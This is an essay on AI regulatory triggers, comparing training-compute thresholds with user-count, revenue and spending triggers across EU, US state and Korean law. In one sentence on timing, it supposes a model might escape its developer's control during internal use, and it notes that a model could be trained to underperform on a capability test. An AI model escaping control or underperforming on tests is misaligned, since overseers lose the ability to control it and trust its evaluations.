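# Exposure-based and capability-based triggers for AI risk regulation

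## What a regulatory trigger measures, and two ways AI can do harm

A regulatory trigger is a measured or assessed fact that brings a legal duty into force for someone. Tax, banking and workplace-safety law use triggers such as a firm's revenue, a bank's assets or the number of people on a payroll. Most governments that regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have chosen the amount of computing used to train a model. That amount roughly indicates what the model can do, but not how many people use it or how they would manage without it, and some of the harms AI can cause depend mainly on those two things.

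Triggers usually take the form of a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that the state's governor requested, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule under which a quantity above a fixed value brings more scrutiny than one below it. The rule identifies the duty-holder, the person or firm that must act. For instance, the Federal Reserve supervises American banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in total assets. The rule also exempts everyone else, which is often the reason for having it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends computing thresholds partly on the grounds that only a few companies can carry out training runs large enough to cross them, and only once or twice a year.

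A trigger also determines when a duty starts, which depends largely on the quantity it measures. A developer can estimate its computing needs before training, but can test a model only once it exists and count users only after release. A duty to choose training data carefully is of little use if the developer learns after release that the duty applied.

AI policy has two competing kinds of trigger. A capability-based trigger measures what a model can do, using either tests or a proxy such as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. An exposure-based trigger measures how many people, decisions or institutions a harm could reach, and how strongly it could affect them. The obvious measure of exposure is the number of users, but hours of use or the share of a country's banks that buy from one supplier would also qualify.

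### A weapon and a slant

Suppose a model can guide a person with modest training in biology through making a dangerous pathogen. A single user could then carry out an attack that harms people who have never heard of the model, and the damage would be the same whether the model had a thousand users or a hundred million. A larger user base is more likely to include someone who intends such an attack, but a model that cannot provide this help does not pose this risk at any scale, so the risk depends mainly on capability.

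Diffuse harm builds up from many ordinary uses of a model and has no single misuse or failure as its cause. For example, an assistant that a hundred million people consult every day might lean slightly to one side on a contested question, though no single answer does any damage that a court would recognise. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) base their account of harm on such cases in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Chat assistants influence what information people see and how they see it. The effect on each person is gradual, but the small effects add up when very many people use the same model. The study's examples include a model that tends to argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, and one that falls back on gender stereotypes in creative writing. Neither model needs to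 be near the technological frontier to cause this kind of harm.

Röttger and colleagues think harm through reach is probably less severe, since reach alone does not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but is almost certainly happening now because people already use these models so widely. Experts still disagree about how likely the catastrophic cases are. Wide use and a plausible mechanism are good reasons to expect some harm through reach, but they don't show how large it is. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers on the EU's AI law, the European Commission accepts the general point that models behind the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through reach.

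Disaster researchers use a similar pair of terms. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, defines intensive risk as the risk from severe events of moderate to low frequency, and extensive risk as the risk from mild events that happen often.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The same field splits a risk into parts, including hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is a process or activity that may cause harm. UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017), a glossary entry from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines exposure as the situation of people, housing, infrastructure and other assets in hazard-prone areas. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people or systems more susceptible to a hazard's effects.

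Two typhoons of 2013 show why the split is useful. Both reached Category 5, the top of the scale. Lekima, in October, had winds of around 240 kilometres per hour and harmed nobody. Haiyan, a month later, had winds of 315 kilometres per hour, affected 11 million people and caused more than 6,000 casualties. Haiyan was stronger, but PreventionWeb's *Exposure* attributes the difference in harm to what lay in each storm's path, since there was nothing in Lekima's path to hit.

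PreventionWeb has also set the three parts out as a formula, which Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, apply to AI:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

They illustrate it with a chemical plant. The owner can use less dangerous chemicals (a smaller hazard), build far from towns (less exposure) or give workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). In a longer version, they divide the product by the ability to cope, so risk grows without limit where recovery is impossible.

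For the weapon, the exposed people are those within range of the pathogen, whoever uses the model. For the slanted assistant, they are mostly the users. That makes it possible to compare two models for diffuse harm, here with invented figures:

| | Strong specialist model | Weaker popular assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users (exposure) | 500,000 | 100 million |
| Slanted answers per user per year (hazard) | 10 | 3 |
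| Chance that a slanted answer leads to a worse decision (vulnerability) | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 |
| Expected worse decisions per year | 100,000 | 1,500,000 |

The specialist model does about thirteen times as much harm per user as the popular assistant. The assistant still does fifteen times as much harm in total because it has two hundred times as many users. A capability-based trigger set between the two would cover the specialist model but not the assistant. If only the specialist model could help with a pathogen, the trigger would cover the right model for the weapon risk but the wrong one for the slant.

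The multiplication assumes that each additional user adds the same amount of harm, but a slant that reaches half of voters may change a government, while one that reaches a tenth may change nothing. It also assumes that decisions are separate, although a hundred million people nudged in one direction can have a different effect from the same number making scattered mistakes. Finally, it uses averages, which can hide differences between users. For example, if 10 million of the popular assistant's users get 12 slanted answers a year, each with a 2.3% chance of leading to a worse decision, and the other 90 million get 2 answers, each with a 0.3% chance, the averages across users are the same as those in the table. But the total is 3.3 million worse decisions, more than double, because the heaviest users are also the easiest to sway.

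Hendrycks and Mazeika write that their multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". The UN's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* treats disaster risk as a function of the three parts without specifying its form. The case of zero exposure does carry over safely from storms to software, since a biased model that nobody uses does no diffuse harm.

### Reach, reliance and substitutability

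"How much people use it" covers at least three different quantities. Reach is the number of people who directly use a model or service in a set period. Reliance is how much worse a person or institution performs when the service goes away. Substitutability is how quickly and cheaply users could switch to another supplier or to working without AI.

A chat assistant might have 50 million monthly users who ask it for recipes and birthday rhymes. If it shut down, most of them would use a search engine instead. A service that sorts incoming patients in the emergency departments of six hospitals might have only a few thousand staff as users. If it stopped, patients would wait longer and some would come to harm, because the hospitals gave up their old procedure years ago and newer staff never learned it. A trigger set at ten million users would cover the chat assistant but not the hospital service.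 Röttger and colleagues similarly exclude the use of models in healthcare, finance and infrastructure from their definition of reach, because it concerns where and how people use a model rather than how many do.

People can also rely heavily on a system that is easy to replace. Programmers who work at half speed without an AI assistant depend on it, but they can switch in an afternoon if a rival product is as good. Switching can be harder than it looks, because the rival may run on the same underlying model, and a supplier that can take on one new customer may not be able to take on all of them at once.

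The quantity that matters depends on the harm. A slant does harm by reaching many people, and substitutability offers little protection because people rarely switch away from a fault they cannot see. For an outage, reliance and substitutability matter most, and the number of users may be nearly useless as a measure. In the disaster vocabulary, reliance is closer to vulnerability, and substitutability to the ability to cope. The wider sense of exposure in AI regulation, which includes how strongly a harm would strike, covers reach, reliance and substitutability. Reach is easier to measure than reliance, because a provider can calculate it from its own records, while reliance becomes visible mainly when the service stops.

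### Structural risk

Writers on AI used to sort its risks into misuse, where a person uses a system with bad intent, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. The pathogen case is plainly misuse. The slanted assistant fits neither category well, because its users are ordinary people asking ordinary questions and nothing has visibly malfunctioned. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories cover only the last step in the chain of causes. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which means also examining how a technology changes the situation in which people act.

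Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to bring on the war and widen it. If that reading is right, a technology contributed to a catastrophe while working exactly as its builders intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking whether the risk would fall if one person or firm behaved differently. Where the causes are structural, it often would stay about the same. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set it off.

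Competition also affects how companies set up their AI systems. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its rivals.

A later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, credits Zwetsloot and Dafoe with introducing the idea and warns that a separate category of structural risks would have vague boundaries. The warning seems right, as the slanted assistant shows. Nobody misuses it, but one firm trained it and could retrain it, so a duty on that firm would do some good. No single firm is responsible for the disruption of labour markets by AI in general. Röttger and colleagues set that problem aside because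 the EU's AI law regulates specific models.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, offer a finer sorting. They borrow the notion of systemic risk from finance, where it means the breakdown of a whole system as opposed to one of its parts, and distinguish four levels at which AI can produce it:

- Single model: hundreds of applications run on one model, so that a bias in it turns up in hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
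- Multiple models: separate models fail together, for instance because their developers trained them on similar data. Institutions that use them may then move as a herd and make a market panic worse.
- Model and platform: a large platform spreads what a model produces. Their example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced intimate images of people without their consent at scale.
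- Model and institution: a police force, government body or financial firm builds a model into its decisions. Predictive policing that encodes past bias, and then steers officers by it, belongs here.

A user count would work reasonably well for a popular model or a large platform, provided it included people who encounter the model through other companies' products. It would work badly for predictive policing, where the customer may be a single police department, and worse for models that fail together, since each may have few users.

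Hacker and colleagues make a similar objection to training-compute thresholds, which can miss small systems that are deeply embedded in critical infrastructure and catch large ones that hardly anyone has built into anything. They cite image models, well behind the frontier, that people use to "undress" photographs. They accept that lawmakers may have sound reasons to limit duties to some models, such as sparing small firms or giving everyone a clear line, but they object to treating that line as the point where systemic risk begins.

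### Four kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues sort the available thresholds by what they measure, with precedents from other fields of law.

| Kind | Example for AI | Example from another field | When the figure is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US employers with at most 10 staff are exempt from some injury logs | Before development |
| Cost | Training compute, or its price | US air-quality permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Before training, as an estimate |
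| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | A limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly active users | After release |

They advise starting from the purpose of the law. A law to protect start-ups would use headcount or revenue, one to prevent misuse would test for the dangerous ability, and one to deal with large-scale disruption from the adoption of a technology would measure impact. By that reasoning, an impact threshold is right for the slanted assistant and a model threshold for the pathogen.

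These triggers are hard to apply in practice. Headcount works poorly for AI because small companies such as DeepSeek build influential models, while a huge firm in another industry may only be trying the technology out. Model thresholds depend on tests, and it is unclear which tests deserve trust. Impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount, so a model that screens job applicants or tenants may matter more than one with more users. The developer may not know how many users a model has, especially if it is an open model that anyone can download and run. It also matters who does the measuring. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York under which firms judged for themselves whether they were covered, and hardly any visibly complied.

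Training compute does well on most of these practical points. Fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, developers can estimate it before training starts, and the companies that run the data centres may be able to check it. But it is weakly linked to risk, because it does not measure how a model spreads through the economy. Bommasani and colleagues would not use it alone, and think it may work best as an easily applied first filter for identifying developers that deserve a closer look.

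## Training-compute thresholds in Europe, the United States and South Korea

The European Union, South Korea and three American states use training compute to decide which AI models fall under special safety rules. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and South Korea use 10^26 FLOP, and Illinois has modelled its law on California's.

| Law | Training compute | Further conditions | Main duties |
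|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None, though the provider can contest the result | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 FLOP | As in California | As in California, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
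| Illinois, SB 315 | On California's pattern | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | State-of-the-art technology and a possible broad effect on fundamental rights | Manage risks over the system's life, report to the science ministry |

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold counts as having "high impact capabilities" and therefore as posing systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can try to show that the model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can adjust the threshold as the technology changes. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds set out in an annex, including user numbers.

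The first American threshold, 10^26 FLOP, came from an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's legislature used the same figure in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and in SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. Under SB 53, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer. If its revenue and that of its affiliates together exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. The California Department of Technology must review these definitions every year, starting with a report due by January 2027.

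Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the scope of the New York and California laws as identical. New York originally defined large developers by compute, but an amendment later replaced that test with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that Illinois uses the same two tiers and the same $500 million revenue figure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers Illinois's yearly audit requirement the most significant difference, since neither of the other states has one.

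New York's law also limits the kind of harm that developers must plan for. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that "a single incident" will kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. This definition covers an attack with a pathogen but not the gradual effect of a slanted AI assistant, so even a developer well above the compute threshold has no duty to plan for that effect.

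The US federal government has no public training-compute threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models based on criteria it had not specified. The main advantage of a numerical threshold is that developers can work out in advance whether a rule will apply to them, which they can't do when the criteria are unspecified.

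South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration, the safety duties may apply to a system that passes 10^26 FLOP, uses state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that when the law took effect, the government believed no existing model in Korea or abroad met the criteria.

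The Korean law does contain a user count, but for a different duty. A foreign AI company without an office in the country must appoint a local representative if it passes any one of three thresholds:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

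The representative answers the government's inquiries and is legally responsible for safety reports, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an overview by the law firm Cooley. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named the two companies that the rule would most obviously affect. A company that fails to appoint a representative faces a fine of at most 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry is generally not imposing fines in the first year. Korea's exposure-based trigger of a million daily users therefore only gives the government someone to contact, and does not oblige a company to check whether its service is harming those users.

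### Counting the operations

Developers and regulators can estimate training compute with a short formula:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words that it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) are for making a prediction, and about four are for working out how each parameter should change.

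Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold but less than a fifth of the American and Korean figure. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same data, needs far less:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The model's training compute is about a fourteenth of the EU's threshold, however many people use it. A small model is cheap to run, so a company might well choose one for a free assistant. If 100 million people each exchanged 1,000 tokens with it every day, running it would take about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP a day, at about two operations per parameter per token. After about fifteen months, the company would have used more computing to serve its users than to train the model, and none of the computing used to serve them would count towards any threshold in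 the table. The provider would still have the basic documentation and copyright duties that the EU applies to all general-purpose models.

A second method estimates training compute from the number of chips and how long they run. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over five weeks, though chips rarely run at full speed in practice. They estimate that renting the hardware would cost about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run, assuming optimistic prices and excluding the cost of staff and earlier experiments.

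Deciding which operations count is harder. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training) and then improve it with further training on selected examples and feedback. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the research linking compute to performance deals with that stage, later training has usually added about 1% to the compute, and the many firms that fine-tune the same base model would otherwise all have to recount. California and New York also count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes the developer makes. A recital of the AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by another model).

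Whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data can decide whether the law covers a model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. If a separate model with 400 billion parameters generated 5 trillion of those tokens, that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP more. Including it brings the total to 1.3 × 10^25, over the threshold.

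Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise further difficult cases. A training run may crash and restart from an earlier point, and the law must specify whether the repeated computation counts. Future models may keep learning after release, in which case all the computation used to run them might count as training. They think such questions can be answered, but they expect different states to answer them differently and companies to look for the answers that keep them below the threshold.

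### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, make the fullest case for compute thresholds. They reason that more training compute lowers a model's error in predicting text, that lower error tends to bring better capabilities, and that better capabilities tend to bring more risk. Researchers have measured the first relationship in detail and call the resulting curves scaling laws. The other two relationships are weaker. Capabilities can jump suddenly or, on a few tasks, get worse as error falls, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk.

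The case for compute thresholds is mostly practical. Developers carefully plan training runs that cost millions of dollars, so they know roughly how much compute they will use before they start and can take precautions, such as better security, from the first day. They can't easily avoid the threshold, because cutting compute while using the same methods also makes the model worse. A test score is easier to manipulate, since a company can train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the underlying ability. The company that rents out the chips can check how much compute was used without seeing the model or its data. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares small firms.

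Heim and Koessler also give a first-pass rating of other possible measures. For the three that matter most here, their ratings are:

| | Training compute | Capability tests | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | High for some risks, low for others |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | High |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Low to medium | High |
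| Available before training | Yes | No | No |
| Available before release | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Ease of outside checking | High | Medium | Medium |

User numbers compare better with training compute than the debate about them suggests. They are as easy to measure, a threshold based on them is as hard to evade, and for some risks they are the better guide. But they are harder for outsiders to check, and their main disadvantage is timing.

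For this reason, Heim and Koessler want compute used as a first filter. Because it is a crude measure, they argue, it should trigger only fairly light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. The test results should then determine the heavier duties, and a developer should be able to drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. They think the EU's law mostly fits this pattern, provided that its detailed codes tie the required safeguards to test results.

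Three existing filters have been cited as precedents for training-compute thresholds. American environmental regulators study a site more closely if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The other two are European rules for large online platforms and for large-scale processing of personal data, which apply mainly on the basis of how many people are involved. So a first filter does not have to measure what a product can do.

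Heim and Koessler argue that compute also captures some exposure, because people will use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily. This is plausible as a general tendency, but use also depends on price and distribution. A modest model that comes free with a phone may have many more users than the best model on the market. They seem to recognise this, since they suggest combining compute with user numbers to ensure that the most widely used models are covered.

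### Where compute misjudges capability

Compute thresholds also have trouble serving their purpose. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how ever-larger pre-training runs suited regulators, because developers needed scarce chips and energy, which governments could track, and scaling laws roughly predicted what each run would produce. Much of the progress since then has come from other methods.

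In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The same model does better on many tasks if it uses more computing when answering, and that computing does not count toward its training compute. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover. A few months later, the small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

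A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing models in this way can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten, and that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer can substitute for a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. The first saving alone could be as large as the gap between the EU's threshold and California's. An earlier New York State Senate bill covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million, but the final law dropped that clause.

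Finally, researchers keep finding more efficient training methods, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability each year. Regulators would have to lower it to keep covering models with the same abilities. But chips are also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $70 million training run would cost about $7 million after seven years. Many more firms could then afford to cross the threshold, and regulators would have to raise it to exempt them. No single threshold can therefore both cover models with a given ability and exempt small firms for long.

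The growth of the largest training runs adds to the pressure on these thresholds. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the compute used for leading models rises from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about twenty months. In July 2024, officials had a confirmed report of only one model on the European market above 10^25 FLOP, although outside estimates added a few. By the end of that year, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around twenty models that appeared to exceed that threshold.

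Testing directly for dangerous abilities would not be an easy replacement for compute thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if finding a dangerous ability brings new duties, a company has a reason not to look for it. That would work against laws whose main purpose, for now, is to find out what these models can do. Compute thresholds avoid this problem. So do thresholds based on user numbers, because a company has to know roughly how many users it has to run its business.

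### Measuring before or after release

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published by the AI news publication Transformer soon after the SB 1047 veto, defends compute as a cheap way to decide which models to test, because testing every model would ruin start-ups and produce thousands of pointless evaluations. It also makes the usual objection to user numbers, arguing that they and other proposed measures are "even less correlated with model performance" and that many of these measures are available only after release, too late to catch the danger.

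The point about performance is correct, but it counts against user numbers only where the harm depends on the model's ability, as it does with the pathogen but not with the slanted assistant. Timing is a more serious problem, and for sudden catastrophic harm it seems decisive. If a model can give expert help with a weapon, one malicious user in the first week is enough, and a duty that starts at ten million users comes too late. Some harms can occur before release, when the model has no outside users, because thieves may steal it or it may escape its developer's control during internal use.

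It is much weaker for harm that accumulates, because most of that harm comes after the count is available. Suppose an assistant gains 5 million users a month until it reaches 100 million after twenty months, and a law imposes duties at 10 million. The assistant reaches the threshold after two months, with 10 million user-months of exposure, or 1% of the 1,000 million it accumulates over the whole period. If officials need another six months to confirm the figure and bring the duties into force, that delay raises the share of exposure that comes before the duties apply to 16%.

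The example assumes that use grows steadily and that harm is proportional to use. A company that adds an assistant to an app with 200 million users could pass any threshold overnight. But the company knows roughly how many people it is about to reach, so a law could require it to act on its own forecast. Lost skills and habits of dependence are a harder case, since they may persist after the provider fixes the product. Some duties, such as choosing training data carefully, have to come early.

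Little is lost if other duties start only once a service is popular. These include monitoring complaints, reporting incidents, giving researchers access to data and testing for political slant. The duties don't all need the same trigger, so a sensible law could tie early ones to training compute and later ones to use.

South Korea's rule for local representatives uses a foreign service's average daily users over the last three months of the previous year. A service that launches in January and has five million daily Korean users by February therefore does not meet the user test until the following year. A monthly count with a short deadline would remove most of that delay.

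California's own criteria would favour compute over any alternative. In its yearly review, the California Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Yet California's heavier duties already depend on the previous year's revenue, a figure that usually arrives after release. A laboratory that has raised billions but sold nothing is not a large frontier developer, whatever its model can do. Under New York's matching definitions, it would have to report incidents and publish a short transparency report when it released a model, but it would not have to write a safety framework. Lawmakers have thus accepted a late measure to spare smaller companies, even for catastrophic risk, where the case against late measures is strongest.

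### Revenue and spending

A revenue or spending trigger applies to a company instead of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. Because planned spending counts, the duties can start before a product exists, which avoids the weakness of California's revenue test.

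They compare AI developers to banks, which regulators supervise as firms because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time because a medicine does not change after it leaves the factory. AI models change constantly, so a rule for models requires officials to decide when an updated version counts as new. A rule for companies lets the developer report at regular intervals on everything it is training or running. It can also cover risks that belong to no particular model, such as a disloyal employee or the theft of a secret training method.

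A company might try to stay below a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that evasion would be obvious in a field with only five to ten relevant American firms. They admit to having no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, because a spending threshold would then miss many of the developers that matter.

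Their proposed spending trigger would cover more of the risk from exposure than a compute threshold. They argue that a system used by hundreds of millions of people could cause widespread damage even if the underlying model had no catastrophic abilities, for instance if attackers hijacked it. They also expect the biggest AI developers to build the most widely used systems. If so, a spending trigger would cover much of the exposure without measuring it. It could even cover the assistant with 8 billion parameters if its developer spent over $1 billion a year on advanced AI, because the duties could extend to everything the firm does. By contrast, the safety framework that New York requires applies only to a company's frontier models. A spending trigger would still miss a small firm that builds a popular app on someone else's free model, or one that supplies a handful of hospitals.

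The investment firm a16z prefers thresholds based on revenue. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) want to protect what they call Little Tech, the small companies in which a16z invests. The firm has an obvious interest, but their criticism of rules that count training costs has substance. Several firms may each pay for part of a model's training. If one spends $10 million refining a model that cost another firm $40 million to pre-train, it is unclear whose total should count. They estimate that the final training run for one of DeepSeek's distilled models cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind it, including Meta's work on the base model, cost close to $1 billion. Revenue is easier to attribute, and companies that have it can afford legal help.

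This is a good argument about who can bear the cost of regulation. The proposals that they cite put the line anywhere from $5 million, in Colorado, to $550 billion, in a bill in Congress on the market power of online platforms, which suggests how little agreement there is even on that. Appenzeller and Perault go further and claim that revenue reflects how people use an AI system. It reflects how much they pay for it, which can be quite different when most users pay nothing. Here are two companies, with invented figures:

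| | Free assistant | Professional coding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 500,000 |
| Share who pay | 2% | 100% |
| Price per month | $20 | $100 |
| Revenue per year | $480 million | $600 million |

A revenue threshold of $500 million would cover the coding tool but not the assistant, although the assistant has two hundred times as many users. Advertising would narrow this gap between revenue and use, since free users would then bring in money. Freely downloadable models widen it, because their developer may earn nothing from people who run them on their own machines. Total revenue can also overstate how much a model is used. California counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, so a phone maker with a little-used model could pass the test on phone sales.

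A law's reach also depends on how it combines its tests. California's heavier duties apply only to companies that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so the revenue test can only narrow the group that meets the compute threshold. Adding a user threshold as a third requirement would narrow it further. Korea requires a foreign company to appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three tests. A company offering the free assistant with 8 billion parameters to a million daily users in Korea would therefore need a representative even if it had no revenue. Offering the same model would not bring the company under California's SB 53, however many users it had.

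## User numbers in the EU AI Act's test for systemic risk

Under the EU's AI Act, the free assistant with 8 billion parameters could face the duties for models with systemic risk because of how many people use it. It took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, far below the 10^25 FLOP at which the Act presumes such a risk. It still counts as a general-purpose model, because the European Commission generally applies that label to models that can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. The Commission can individually designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk, and user numbers are among the criteria it must consider.

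### What the annex counts

Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, includes the seven criteria in Annex XIII:

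- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or an estimate based on cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on capability tests, its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its impact on the EU's internal market through its reach
- the number of registered end-users.

The law presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach once it has been made available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. It sets no equivalent threshold for end-users.

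A model could meet the business presumption with very little use, because the wording refers to businesses that have access to the model. If a cloud company with 12,000 registered business customers in the EU adds a model to its catalogue, the presumption seems to apply from the first day, even if only 40 of them try it. It would not apply to a free assistant with 30 million users in the EU and no business accounts, although a political slant would do far more harm in the assistant than in the cloud company's model. In that case, the Commission would have to decide how many end-users are enough.

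The presumption for models available to 10,000 businesses has less effect than the one for training compute, which brings the heavier duties unless the provider successfully contests it. A model available to that many businesses meets only one of seven criteria, and its provider has no new duties until the European Commission decides that the model poses systemic risk. The Commission does not expect providers below the compute threshold to notify it.

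The Act also does not require providers to include user numbers in their technical documentation, even for models with systemic risk. Annex XI lists what this documentation must contain, including the number of parameters, the computation used for training and the energy consumed.

### Whether systemic risk requires advanced capabilities

Annex XIII fits poorly with the Act's definition of systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. On a literal reading, a model without high-impact capabilities poses no systemic risk even with 100 million users, although wide use can make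 a risk from an advanced model serious enough to count.

The Act's preamble supports both capability-based and exposure-based triggers. *Recital 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) starts from the premise that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, but the same sentence treats either high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as sufficient.

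The Commission has not been consistent either. Its July 2025 guidelines, in the copy published by PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, then mention the power to designate other models under Annex XIII. The Commission's questions and answers list reach, scalability and scaffolding (software around a model that extends what it can do) as possible causes of systemic risk in weaker models. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission's *General FAQ* states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

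The wider reading seems better for deciding which models the Commission may designate. Article 51 refers to equivalent capabilities *or* an equivalent impact, and the mention of impact would add nothing if every designated model also needed frontier capabilities.

The definition causes more trouble after designation, when the provider must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. If those risks are by definition specific to frontier capabilities, the provider of a popular but mediocre model could argue that it has none to assess. The most important duty might then require nothing of the provider, even if the Commission had successfully defended the designation.

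Röttger and colleagues are more confident. They conclude that taking reach into account is legally feasible, though they leave open how much weight it should have. They cite Article 3(65) in support because it mentions reach, but they do not discuss its opening words.

### A method for counting users

Their study contains a detailed plan for quantifying reach. It is one of six outside studies on general-purpose models that the Joint Research Centre released in October 2025, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). It does not represent the Commission's position.

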